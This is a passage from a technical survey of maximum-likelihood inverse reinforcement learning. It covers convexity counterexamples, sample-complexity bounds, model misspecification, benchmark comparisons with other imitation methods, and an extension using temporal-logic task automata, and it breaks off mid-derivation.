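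A demonstration that stops early is more of a problem, because it can make the negative log-likelihood non-convex even when nothing is random. Suppose an expert at a fork chooses the road to a junction over a single dry road, and the recording ends there. The negative log-likelihood is log(1 + exp(−γV)), where V = log(1 + exp(w)) is the value of the junction and w is the weight on mud. As w goes from very negative to very positive, this falls from about 0.69 towards 0. A convex function that is bounded above on the whole line must be constant, so this one is not convex.

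Under the averaging rule, the negative log-likelihood can fail to be convex even when no recording is cut off. In an example with the same fork and junction, the expert takes the single dry road to the goal. Leaving out the goal reward, the junction is worth w·exp(w) / (1 + exp(w)), and the negative log-likelihood is the logarithm of 1 plus the exponential of γ times that value. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.693 at w = −10 and 0.592 at w = −2. At the midpoint, w = −6, it is 0.686, which is above the average of 0.642 and so violates convexity. When the mud is very bad, the modelled expert almost never steps in it, so the junction is worth nearly as much as the dry road and the choice at the fork carries almost no information. The junction is worth least when the mud is bad enough to matter but mild enough that the modelled expert sometimes steps in it.

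The convexity claim is therefore false in general under the paper's own definitions, because of the value rule. This means convexity cannot guarantee that gradient descent reaches the best weights. It does not show that the fits in the 2017 experiments were poor, and descent would find the single minimum in this small example. The description "smooth" is also doubtful, because Asadi and Littman's example shows that the averaging rule can give several sets of values for the same reward.

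### How fast the estimates converge

The 2022 and 2026 guarantees concern different kinds of convergence. The 2022 guarantee is that the algorithm approaches the best fit to its data as it runs for longer, and the 2026 guarantee is that this best fit approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows.

Zeng and colleagues allow rewards that are not linear in the weights, such as neural networks. They assume that the reward's gradient is bounded and does not change too abruptly. They also assume that, under any policy, every state can be reached from every other and the influence of the starting state fades at a geometric rate. Over K rounds with a step size proportional to 1/√K, the bound on the average squared gradient of the likelihood shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The bound on the average gap in log-probabilities between the working policy and the optimal one for the current reward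 shrinks at the same rate.

For a nonlinear reward, this means only that the algorithm comes close to points where the likelihood is flat, which might be poor local optima. With a linear reward, the averaged likelihood is concave, so a flat point is the best fit. The assumption about the environment also fails for tasks where the agent stays at the goal once it gets there, because it can't return to other states. Strictly, then, the theorem doesn't cover the puddle grid unless each run restarts.

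Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error from having only n demonstrations. Their result applies to the min-max form with a linear reward, bounded weights and features, and a fixed number of steps, and it requires the demonstrations to be independent draws from the expert's policy. The bound on the weights covers those that can be identified from the expert's behaviour. The result does not require the demonstrations to cover every state, or the expert's behaviour to fit any reward in the class exactly.

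The error measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the probability the expert gives a trajectory to the probability the learner gives it. The divergence is zero when the two behave identically. With high probability, once the number of demonstrations n is large enough, the learner's divergence is at most a constant times that of the best policy in the class, plus a term of order 1/n. Earlier results for IRL had rates of 1/√n for the excess risk. Cutting such a term to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations at the 1/n rate, rather than the hundred times needed at 1/√n.

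The shortfall depends on the demonstrations only through F, and with n demonstrations the error in F is roughly 1/√n. Because J is curved, this error moves the minimising weights by a proportional amount. The excess shortfall is at most of the order of the product of the errors in F and in the weights, which is 1/n. Most of the technical work is showing that the curvature of J cannot change too quickly between the best weights and the fitted ones.

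The bound on the weights has the same rate, but it applies to their squared error, so the error itself shrinks like 1/√n. The bound also scales the squared error in each direction by the curvature of J in that direction. At the junction, where the expert takes the muddy road one time in ten, the curvature is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a hundred choices determine the mud weight to within about 0.33. If the expert takes the muddy road one time in a thousand, the same precision requires about 9,000 choices. The bound holds equally in both cases because it discounts errors that barely change the expert's predicted behaviour, though such errors may matter a good deal elsewhere. The data give no information about directions with no curvature, so the theorem covers only the remaining combinations of weights.

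For experts who fit the model in a deterministic environment, it has also been proved that no method can achieve an error below order d/n, where d is the number of weights, even if it is given their approximate values in advance. The upper bound depends on d and n in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. The constants in the two proofs differ by a factor of around 100,000 when both bounds are stated at probability one half, so the bounds don't help predict the size of an error.

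### What luck costs

In a random environment, the min-max form needs more data than the likelihood for the same precision. For example, suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between a plain road and a road with a café that is open half the time, where an open café is worth θ. The likelihood uses how often the expert takes the café road, while the min-max form uses how often the expert finds the café open, which also varies with the café's random opening. The min-max form needs three times as many observations if the expert takes the café road half the time, and eleven times as many if the expert takes it nine times in ten.

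Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express this through what they call the effective dimension, which replaces d in the error rate. In large samples, when the expert fits the model, it is exactly d for the likelihood. For the min-max form it is d plus a term for the variance that comes from the environment. (With one weight, the café example gives 3 and 11.)

In the café example the likelihood is also convex, because no choice follows the coin toss, so there is no reason to prefer the other method. In longer tasks a user may have to choose between an objective that wastes data and one that may be hard to optimise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and efficient to compute under random transitions, even for small tables of states. They expect maximum likelihood to reach the optimal rate, but have not proved a finite-sample bound for the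 weights it estimates.

### When cloning should do as well or better

Behavioural cloning is a special case of the min-max form. For any policy, the reward for each action can be set to the log-probability that the policy gives it. These probabilities sum to 1, so every state has a log-sum-exp value of zero and planning ahead does not change the policy. Fitting a reward of this kind is therefore the same as fitting the policy directly, with finite data and even in a random environment.

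The two methods therefore differ statistically in which set of candidates is smaller and whether it contains the expert. With d reward weights and n demonstrations in a deterministic environment, the divergence from an expert who fits the model falls as d/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that Foster and colleagues proved the same rate in 2024 for cloning a policy whose log-probabilities depend on d features. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 64 reward weights, while a full policy table for its four moves has 49,152 free probabilities, three for each square. If the grid were deterministic, the rates alone would suggest that cloning the table needs several hundred times as many demonstrations as fitting the reward weights.

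Cloning does better when the behaviour is simple but no available reward explains it. A driver who bears right at every fork, wherever it leads, follows a policy with one parameter. A reward built from mud and distance cannot reproduce that habit, even with more demonstrations.

The comparison changes if the learner only has to earn as much reward as the expert. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, within the allowed bounds, then matching feature totals limits the loss, as in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, whether or not the learner reproduces the expert's distribution over trajectories. This bound shrinks only as 1/√n, and it has an extra term for the entropy bonus, which the user has to reduce as data accumulate. But it can hold where cloning fails badly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, with continuous actions, the worst-case errors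 of a class of methods that includes cloning grow exponentially with the length of the task. Reward learning avoids this because it uses knowledge of how the environment responds to a mistake.

The comparison calls for caution, mainly because the theory gives IRL the exact transition probabilities but gives cloning no information in their place. The theory also does not account for the computation needed to fit the estimate.

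### When the model of the expert is wrong

An IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward turns into actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) observe that the standard models are known to be wrong in most applications and that few researchers have studied how much this matters. Others have tried to make the models more detailed or learn them from data. Skalse and Abate instead look for necessary and sufficient conditions that describe which errors each model can tolerate.

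Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. It lists optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation as the three most common models, and separately analyses small changes in the observed policy and wrong parameters in the model. The 2011 version of MLIRL is close to Boltzmann rationality but usually not identical, because that term normally means a softmax over optimal action values. A result about one of the three models may therefore not apply unchanged to the 2011 version.

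Both kinds of error are easy to produce in the earlier examples. Suppose the expert on the puddle grid discounts at γ = 0.8, gives puddles a weight of −5, and makes a single choice between two plans, wading and walking round. The plans' values, worked out earlier, are 3 and 2.68, so the softmax expert wades 58% of the time. A learner that knows the other weights but assumes γ = 0.9 will reproduce this 58% exactly with a puddle weight of −4.10. More data will narrow the estimate around this wrong weight, and the fit will show no sign of the error.

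Small changes in behaviour can also mean large changes in reward. An expert who takes the muddy road once in 1,000 choices has a mud weight of −6.9, and one who takes it once in 10,000 has a weight of −9.2. The two policies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a few recording errors would be enough to make one look like the other.

The 2026 guarantees cover wrong models in a narrower sense. As the data grow, the fitted weights approach those whose policy has the smallest divergence from the expert's, but the theorem does not establish that these are the expert's own weights. In the puddle example, the weights with the smallest divergence include the −4.10.

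The smallest achievable divergence can be large even when the expert acts optimally. For example, an expert might face ten forks in a row, each with two equally good branches that share the same features, and always go left. The learner has to choose between the branches with equal probability at every fork, whatever its weights. Its divergence from the expert is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, and more data cannot reduce it, yet the learner earns as much reward as the expert. If the left branches happened to pass a café and the features recorded this, the fitted model would attribute the habit to a reward for cafés, and the weight on that feature would rise as far as its bounds allowed.

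Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a bound for the likelihood, which is more sensitive to a mismatch between the model and the expert. The bound holds for any number of demonstrations, but it includes a term for the largest ratio of the expert's probability of a trajectory to the model's. That ratio can be infinite even when the average divergence is finite, and the bound then provides no guarantee.

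### From a bound to a fitted reward

The constants in these results are too loose for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. For the junction with one muddy choice in ten, the general bounds in the 2026 proof require about 3,300 observed choices before the 1/n guarantee takes effect at 95% confidence, whereas ordinary large-sample statistics gives a usable estimate from a hundred.

The likelihood guarantee also assumes that the learner has found the best weights, or that the remaining gap in average log-likelihood is known. The bound includes twice that gap, but Algorithm 1 stops after a chosen number of passes without reporting it. The bounds do not account for errors in the transition probabilities, because the proofs assume those probabilities are exact.

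The divergence bounds concern behaviour in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Transferring the learned reward to a different environment requires the weights to be right in directions that the original task may hardly have tested. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran no experiments and say that empirical work has to establish how their results translate to practical problems. Practical problems can have too few demonstrations for the theory to be useful. Zeng and colleagues' main robotics benchmark gives each method a single expert trajectory, and at n = 1 a bound of order d/n cannot be used to predict which method will do better.

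## Comparisons with other methods in simulated tasks

Researchers usually compare IRL methods on simulated tasks, where the reward is known and they can score each learned policy by how much reward it earns. Versions of MLIRL have done well in these comparisons since 2011, although the people running the tests had usually helped design the method.

### Seven methods on one grid

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested MLIRL on a 16-by-16 grid similar to Abbeel and Ng's. They divided it into 16 square regions and gave each region its own feature, so the reward had 16 weights, which they chose at random. Each move had a 30% chance of failing. The expert followed the optimal policy for the true reward, and each demonstration ended after 60 steps. The researchers gave every method increasing numbers of demonstrations and averaged the results over five repetitions.

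MLIRL was compared with six other methods. Five already existed: maximum entropy IRL, Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching, a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching called Projection, Multiplicative Weights Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL) and Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL). MWAL and LPAL search for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under any weights the method allows. The sixth method, LPIRL, was new, and rearranges LPAL's linear program to return reward weights instead of only a policy.

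With 30 or more demonstrations, MLIRL's policy earned more reward than any other method's. LPAL and LPIRL also did well, while maximum entropy IRL did worse. The paper's explanation is that maximum entropy IRL suits very long demonstrations and these were short. Maximum entropy IRL did better in the later highway experiment, which used longer demonstrations, but that experiment also changed the task, the features and the expert. No experiment varied the length alone, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

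Some of MLIRL's lead may come from how the researchers turned rewards into behaviour. Where a method returned only a reward, they used a softmax policy, so a method that returned small weights would have been scored on nearly random behaviour. MLIRL fits the size of its weights to this kind of policy, but Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do not mention rescaling the other methods' weights. The softmax policy would not explain the lead over LPAL, which produces a policy directly.

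As in Abbeel and Ng's test, the design favoured reward learning, because the true reward was an exact weighted sum of the learners' features. Thirty demonstrations supplied 1,800 recorded choices for fitting 16 weights. The demonstrations started from a fixed distribution of squares, and the test runs apparently did too. A learner could therefore badly misjudge a region that the expert never entered and lose little reward, provided it also stayed out. The result is good evidence that MLIRL uses demonstrations efficiently when its assumptions about the reward hold, but weak evidence of how it performs in situations the expert never showed. With five repetitions, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the average, so small gaps between methods could easily be due to chance.

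In the same experiment, methods that gave the demonstrations a higher probability mostly earned more reward as well. This correlation is useful with real data, where the true reward is unknown and likelihood may be the only available score. Later work on several experts shows that it does not always hold.

### Likelihood or squared error?

Ratia and colleagues objected to grids with random rewards because a method can do well on them just by finding the goal. They built two grids with more structure and used them to compare likelihood maximisation with MWAL and with policy matching, which minimises squared error. One of the three researchers, Montesano, had co-written the 2009 paper that introduced the version of the likelihood method they used.

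In one grid, the agent had to follow a narrow passage past a pit to reach the best corner. The likelihood method averaged 0.987 over ten runs, compared with 0.996 for the expert, and the other two methods both scored above 0.95. In the other grid, only the goal and certain paths to it gave any reward, and all three methods came close to the expert's 0.936. The methods therefore performed similarly despite the added structure.

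The methods differed much more clearly on the sailing task that Ratia and colleagues had used to time their derivative calculations. A boat had to reach a goal quickly in a changing wind, and the reward was a weighted sum of six features. Five of the true weights lay between −1 and −4, but sailing into the wind had a weight of −100,000. Each method learned from 5,120 demonstrations, and the expert's average reward was −11.76.

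| Method | Average reward | States where the best action matches the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −11.76 | 93.9% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | 90.9% |
| MWAL | −15,440 | 83.9% |

The large gap in reward comes from rare mistakes. Ignoring discounting, a boat that made one move into the wind every 60 voyages or so would incur the same loss as policy matching. Ratia and colleagues confirm that a small number of these moves caused most of the loss. They also suspect sampling noise in policy matching's results, which ranged from −416 to −2,035 depending on how they computed the derivative.

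They attribute some of the other methods' failures on the grids to local minima, and the shape of the two objectives makes this plausible. In the junction example with β = 1, suppose the expert always takes the dry road but the current weights give it a probability of only 1%. If the dry road's value rises slightly relative to the muddy one's, the log-likelihood increases at a rate of 0.99 per unit, while the squared distance between the two policies falls at a rate of only 0.04. Squared error is almost flat when the learner's policy gives the expert's action a very low probability, so a gradient method can stall there.

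### Several experts without labels

Demonstrations often come from people who want different things. If some drivers are in a hurry and others want a safe trip, a single reward fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues designed MLIRL partly for this problem, which they call learning about multiple intentions. The learner must infer both the rewards and which demonstrations share one.

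Their solution uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some information is missing. The user chooses the number of clusters, K. Each cluster j has its own reward weights θⱼ and a share ρⱼ of the demonstrations, and both start at random values. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

1. **Expectation.** Compute the probability that demonstration i belongs to cluster j: zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ Π πⱼ(s, a) / Z. The product runs over the demonstration's state-action pairs, πⱼ is the softmax policy for θⱼ, and Z makes the probabilities for each demonstration add up to 1.
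2. **Maximisation.** Set each share ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over the demonstrations, then run MLIRL once for each cluster, using zᵢⱼ as the weight on demonstration i.

For example, suppose two equally common types of driver pass the muddy junction. One takes the muddy road 10% of the time and the other 50%. A demonstration in which a driver takes the dry road three times in a row has probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under the first type and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second. The algorithm therefore assigns the demonstration to the first type with probability 0.85. In the next maximisation step, the demonstration has a weight of 0.85 in that type's cluster and 0.15 in the other.

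When a new person appears, the learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that they belong to each cluster, given their behaviour so far. It averages the clusters' rewards, weighted by these probabilities, and plans to maximise the average. This gives the highest expected reward if the fitted rewards are on a common scale, which is doubtful. As the junction showed, more consistent experts get larger fitted weights, so a cluster of very consistent drivers can dominate the average even when it is not the most likely one.

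The first test of the clustering was very small, using 12 demonstrations on the five-by-five puddle grid, five from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed five clusters and ran ten rounds of EM. Two of the resulting policies were distinct, and the other three were copies. The method put the unambiguous demonstrations in the right clusters and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters. The researchers identified by hand which clusters matched the two experts.

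The second test used a highway simulator with three lanes, an off-road strip on each side and other cars to avoid or hit. One person drove in four styles. "Safe" avoided both collisions and the off-road strips, "Student" avoided only collisions, "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car and did not mind leaving the road. The demonstrations lasted between ten seconds and two minutes. Each of the seven methods was run inside EM with six clusters, and the resulting policies were scored on a new Student drive. MLIRL and maximum entropy IRL did best. EM with either of them also did better than learning from the new drive alone or pooling all the demonstrations as if one expert had produced them. Pooling was a weak baseline here because it mixed demonstrations that avoided collisions with ones that sought them.

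EM can settle on a poor solution if it starts badly. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) measured this in *LiMIIRL* on 100 randomly generated grids, which agents with three terrain preferences crossed from bottom to top. They compared random starting values with values found by first grouping demonstrations with similar feature totals. The average negative log-likelihood on new demonstrations was almost the same, 20.05 for random starts and 19.65 for grouping first. But the clustering error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for random starts against 0.03 for grouping first, and the reward lost by using the learned rewards was 6.75 against 3.70. Two solutions can therefore predict behaviour about equally well while one has much worse rewards. These runs used maximum entropy IRL inside EM. They tried MLIRL only in a smaller set of checks, where grouping first also appeared to help.

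### When one person changes their mind

EM clustering assumes that each demonstration has a single purpose throughout. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet dropped that assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015). Their example is a driver heading for lunch by highway who switches to another route when a toll comes into effect. Their algorithm learns several rewards together with the probability of switching between them in each state. If switching is impossible, the algorithm reduces to EM clustering with MLIRL, which they treated as the state of the art and aimed to outperform.

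The comparison used two five-by-five grids and GPS traces from 59 Singapore taxis that shared an origin and a destination. In one grid, the expert preferred either land or water and could switch preference at two squares, with probability 0.5 in one direction and 0.7 in the other. A model that allows such switches gave the demonstrations a higher average log-likelihood than clustering did in all three cases. The averages are over four random instances for each grid and three for the taxis. On the grids, the switching model's log-likelihood was close to the expert's.

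The grid results are unsurprising because the simulated experts did switch. The taxi result is more interesting but harder to interpret. Clustering found two versions of a preference for driving straight to the destination, while the switching model found one such preference and another for a detour along particular roads. But nobody knows what the drivers wanted, and the score covered all 59 traces, including those used for fitting. The switching model includes clustering as a special case, so it can always fit the same data at least as well.

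One part of the study did test an unseen situation. On the second grid, a barrier could make the expert give up and switch to turning back. Nguyen and colleagues removed every demonstration that visited one particular barrier square. The algorithm still estimated the probability of switching there accurately, because it predicted switching from a feature which that square shared with other barrier squares, much as MLIRL applies one puddle weight to every puddle.

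By 2023, clustering with MLIRL was no longer the obvious baseline. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) compared its own likelihood-based switching method with dynamic IRL, which lets rewards change smoothly over time. The switching method predicted behaviour better on a grid with abrupt switches and on records of mice in a labyrinth. Better prediction again did not guarantee a better reward, since dynamic IRL with a well-chosen setting recovered one of the expert's two policies on the grid more accurately (an error of 2.97 compared with 5.58).

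### Simulated robots

Zeng and colleagues compared methods on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using a small neural network as the reward. Their single-loop algorithm, ML-IRL, uses a different value rule from the 2011 method and, on a fixed set of demonstrations, a different objective. Its scores are therefore only indirect evidence about the 2011 method. They tested one version with a reward that depends only on the state and another with a reward that depends on both the state and the action.

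The comparison included behavioural cloning and three methods that train in the simulator. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy to behave so that a classifier cannot distinguish it from the expert. IQ-Learn learns action values and derives the reward from them, while f-IRL learns a reward whose policy is meant to visit the same states as the expert. Each method received one expert trajectory, and the scores are averages over six random seeds.

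| Robot | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state only | ML-IRL, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

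The top learned score on each of the five robots comes from one of the two ML-IRL versions, but neither version beats f-IRL on all five. The lead over f-IRL is also mostly small compared with the variation between runs. On Walker, for example, it is 41 points, while the reported spreads are 121 for ML-IRL and 332 for f-IRL. The ranges for the two methods overlap on every robot except Ant. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with five and ten trajectories, f-IRL had the highest average in three of the ten comparisons. The results clearly support their claim that ML-IRL outperforms cloning and GAIL, but the evidence that it outperforms f-IRL is weak.

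Cloning had only the recorded trajectory, while the other methods could also practise in the simulator and learn to recover from mistakes. In the runs with varying numbers of trajectories, they had one or two million steps of practice. Cloning's collapse in the table therefore reflects its lack of practice as well as its lack of a learned reward.

The comparison also depends on how much effort Zeng and colleagues put into the competing methods. They left adversarial IRL (AIRL), another reward-learning method, out of the main results because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning. They could not reproduce IQ-Learn's published results on Ant and Humanoid, so they copied the scores from the original IQ-Learn paper. They disclosed both decisions, and neither seems unfair, but the comparison is less uniform than it appears in the table.

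Later papers have kept much of this design. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) compares single-loop ML-IRL with the same four methods in MuJoCo. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) builds on ML-IRL and proposes a reward update that never lowers the likelihood, provided the learner can compute policies exactly. Other recent methods learn offline, from fixed datasets and without interacting with the environment. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) reports using 42 random seeds for each offline experiment, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with an offline version of ML-IRL.

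### Moving the reward to a damaged robot

One of the main arguments for learning a reward is that it can remain useful after the environment changes, and Zeng and colleagues also tested this. The expert was a healthy simulated four-legged "ant", and the learner had to control an ant with two disabled legs. In the reward-transfer test, each method learned a reward from the healthy ant, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then used that reward to train the disabled one. In the data-transfer test, each method learned in the disabled ant's environment from the healthy ant's demonstrations.

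| Test | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state only | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward transfer | −1 | 130 | 156 | 188 | 320 |
| Data transfer | −12 | −5 | 189 | 222 | 320 |

ML-IRL led both tests, but training on its transferred reward scored only 59% as high as training on the true reward. Fitting a new reward in the disabled ant's environment raised this to 69%, which suggests that the first reward was partly specific to the healthy body. Zeng and colleagues don't report how much these scores varied, so the lead over f-IRL is hard to judge. The large gap between the learned rewards and the true one is better supported, since all four methods fell well short in both tests.

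## Adding a temporal-logic task through a product automaton

The simulated robots, boats and cars in these comparisons could do well by responding only to their current state. MLIRL assumes that the expert does the same, because its policy has one set of action probabilities for each state, however the expert reached it. Wen, Papusha and Topcu point out in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* that IRL methods built on MDPs share this assumption, and that it fails when a task consists of subtasks. Someone who has to visit square g and then square y should head for g at first and for y afterwards, sometimes from the same square, and a policy that depends only on the square cannot do both reliably.

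A programmer could fix this by hand, adding a flag to the state that records whether g has been visited. The 2017 method generates such flags automatically from a written task description, then runs MLIRL on the enlarged set of states. The switching model of Nguyen and colleagues also lets an expert's aims change partway through a recording, but the learner has to infer when the change happened. With a task description, the learner can calculate the stage of the task at every step.

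### Labels, formulas and co-safety

The description is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which expresses conditions on how events unfold over time. Its basic parts are labels, which are statements such as "this square is g" that are true or false in each state. The user supplies a labelling function L, where L(s) is the set of labels true in state s. A run through the environment therefore produces a sequence of label sets, and the formula is true or false of that sequence.

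LTL combines "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) with operators about time. "Eventually p", written F p, is true if p holds now or at some later step. "p until q", written p U q, is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. The task of visiting g before y is

(¬y U g) ∧ F y,

or, read aloud, "no y until g, and eventually y". The "until" part already requires a visit to g, so the formula does not need a separate F g.

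LTL formulas normally apply to infinite sequences, but demonstrations are finite, so Wen and colleagues use only co-safe LTL. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) defines a formula as co-safe if every infinite sequence that satisfies it has a finite opening stretch whose every continuation also satisfies it. For example, once the robot has visited g and then y, nothing it does later can undo the success. "Always avoid red" is not co-safe, because a robot that has stayed off red for a thousand steps could still step onto it. "Avoid red until the goal" is co-safe if the robot has to reach the goal, but it doesn't restrict what the robot does afterwards.

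Users can ensure that an LTL formula is co-safe by following the syntax in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which allows "and", "or", "next", "until" and "eventually", and permits "not" only directly in front of a single label.

### From the formula to a larger MDP

Standard software can translate a co-safe formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). The DFA has a finite set Q of task stages, an initial stage q_I, a set Q_F of accepting stages that mean success, and a rule δ. If the task is at stage q and the robot enters a state with labels L(s′), the next stage is δ(q, L(s′)). The DFA for visiting g before y needs four stages:

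| Stage | After entering g | After entering y | After entering an unlabelled square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | g done | Failure | Start |
| g done | g done | Success | g done |
| Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Success is permanent because the formula is co-safe. Failure is also permanent in this task, because a robot that visits y before g cannot undo that order.

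The product automaton combines the DFA with the environment. It is an MDP whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a task stage, with the same actions as before. The transition rule is

T̄((s, q), a, (s′, δ(q, L(s′)))) = T(s, a, s′),

and a move to any other stage has probability 0. The environment determines where the robot goes, with the same probabilities as before, and the labels of the new state then determine the stage. As *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) explains, the probability of each path through the environment stays the same. A policy that is memoryless in the product corresponds to a policy with finite memory in the original environment, with one mode of behaviour for each stage.

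Translating a demonstration into the product only requires running the DFA along it. The first state s₀ becomes (s₀, q_I), and each later state sⱼ becomes (sⱼ, qⱼ) with qⱼ = δ(qⱼ₋₁, L(sⱼ)). The actions do not change. The expert does not need to know that the learner uses a DFA. MLIRL then runs on the translated demonstrations as usual, with (s, q) in place of s.

These definitions are slightly inconsistent. Wen (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the 2017 method, evaluates formulas on label sequences that include the first state, but the product starts at stage q_I whatever that state's labels are. A robot that starts on g and goes straight to y therefore satisfies the formula but ends in the failure stage. Starting the product at stage δ(q_I, L(s₀)) would correct this.

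With |Q| stages, the product has |Q| times as many states, so planning takes more computation and the demonstrations have a larger space to cover. The number of stages can grow quickly with the task. For example, visiting ten places in any order requires a separate stage for each combination of places already visited, or 1,024 stages.

### Three cells in a row

A minimal example has three cells in a row, g, A and y, and a robot that starts at A and must visit g before y. From A it can go left to g or right to y. From g it can only return to A, and the run ends at y. The expert goes left to g, back to A, and right to y, so the demonstration contains one left choice and one right choice at A.

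A memoryless policy goes left from A with some fixed probability p. It gives the demonstration a probability of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At that value, the robot goes straight to y half the time, so it succeeds only half the time. A reward of zero everywhere produces exactly this policy, so MLIRL's best fit performs no better than a policy that has learned nothing from the demonstration.

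Random choice can make a memoryless policy succeed more often. With p = 0.99, the robot almost always visits g first, and it succeeds 99% of the time if it has no deadline. However, after first visiting g, it shuttles between g and A and needs an average of 100 choices at A to go right. This policy gives the demonstration a probability of only 0.0099, so maximum likelihood would reject it.

The three cells and four stages make 12 product states, although the robot can reach only five of them from its usual start. The demonstration becomes (A, start), (g, g done), (A, g done), (y, success). The two visits to A are now different states, so a policy can go left in one and right in the other. The demonstration's probability and the chance of success can both approach 1.

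But they will do so only if the features distinguish the stages. If the features describe only the cells, both visits to A offer the same rewards and the same future movements even in the product, so MLIRL calculates the same action values for both and its policy still goes left half the time.

One feature is enough here. It equals 1 for an action that moves the task from start to "g done" or from "g done" to success, and 0 for all other actions. With the 2011 value rule, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a weight of 5 on this feature, the robot goes left on its first visit to A more than 99.9% of the time. On its next visit it goes right only 76% of the time, because going left again just delays the reward by two steps. The robot therefore succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, while the demonstration has a probability of 0.76. Raising the weight to 20 increases the demonstration's probability to 0.98.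 No finite weight maximises it, which is the same separation problem as at the junction.

Wen and colleagues describe how to build such features automatically from the DFA. One example is the probability that an action will bring the task to its success stage for the first time. A related construction, the reward machine, attaches a reward to each move between stages. As *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes, this reward depends on past events but becomes an ordinary MDP reward once the state includes the stage. The progress feature in the three-cell example works the same way, except that MLIRL has to estimate the size of the reward.

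Any extra memory that separates the two choices will raise the likelihood of this demonstration, so the rise from 0.25 to nearly 1 is not evidence that the formula is right. A counter of the robot's visits to A would allow the same fit, and so would assuming that the expert simply alternates between left and right.

### Adding the chance of success to the objective

Likelihood measures only how well the learner predicts what the expert did. The 2017 method therefore adds to the objective the probability that the learned policy will satisfy the formula. In the product, this is the probability of reaching an accepting state, which the learner can calculate for every starting point.

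Write y(s, q) for the probability of success from product state (s, q) under a policy π. It equals 1 in accepting states and 0 in states from which no path leads to success. Everywhere else it is the average over what could happen next:

y(s, q) = Σ π((s, q), a) Σ T̄((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) y(s′, q′),

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next product states. To solve these equations, the learner starts with 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, and applies the formula repeatedly. After k sweeps, each number is the probability of success within k steps. The numbers never fall from one sweep to the next, and they converge to what mathematicians call the least fixed point, the smallest set of values that satisfies the equations.

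The solution for y has to be the smallest one because the averaging formula reduces to y = y in a failure state that the robot never leaves, and any number satisfies that. Starting from 0 gives the right answer.

In the three-cell example, let the robot choose left or right with equal probability. From (A, g done), it goes right half the time and otherwise returns and tries again, so the sweeps give 0.5, then 0.75, and approach 1. From (A, start), success requires going left first, so y is 0.5. The calculation has no discount or deadline, so a policy that takes a long time to finish gets the same score as one that finishes at once.

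The new objective is to minimise

−log-likelihood − μ·G(y),

where G is a differentiable function that does not fall when any success probability rises, and μ > 0 sets how much success matters compared with fit. In the experiments, G is a sum of success probabilities. Increasing that sum by one at μ = 1 justifies making the demonstrations 2.7 times less probable. The log-likelihood is a total over all recorded actions, so doubling the number of demonstrations halves the relative influence of a given μ.

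The thesis and the 2017 paper describe G as a sum over initial states, but the printed formula sums over all product states, including those where the task is partly finished. This changes which improvements count most. It also means two equivalent DFAs of different sizes could give different objectives, although Wen and colleagues write that any equivalent DFA should work and that only the computing time should differ.

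### How the gradient reaches the reward weights

A change in a reward weight affects success through a chain of calculations. It alters the action values, which alter the policy, which alters the probability of success. Wen differentiates each link. For the action values, the thesis uses the simplification described earlier, holding the policy constant. With β = 1, the softmax then gives

∂π(a)/∂θₖ = π(a) [Dₖ(a) − Σ π(b) Dₖ(b)],

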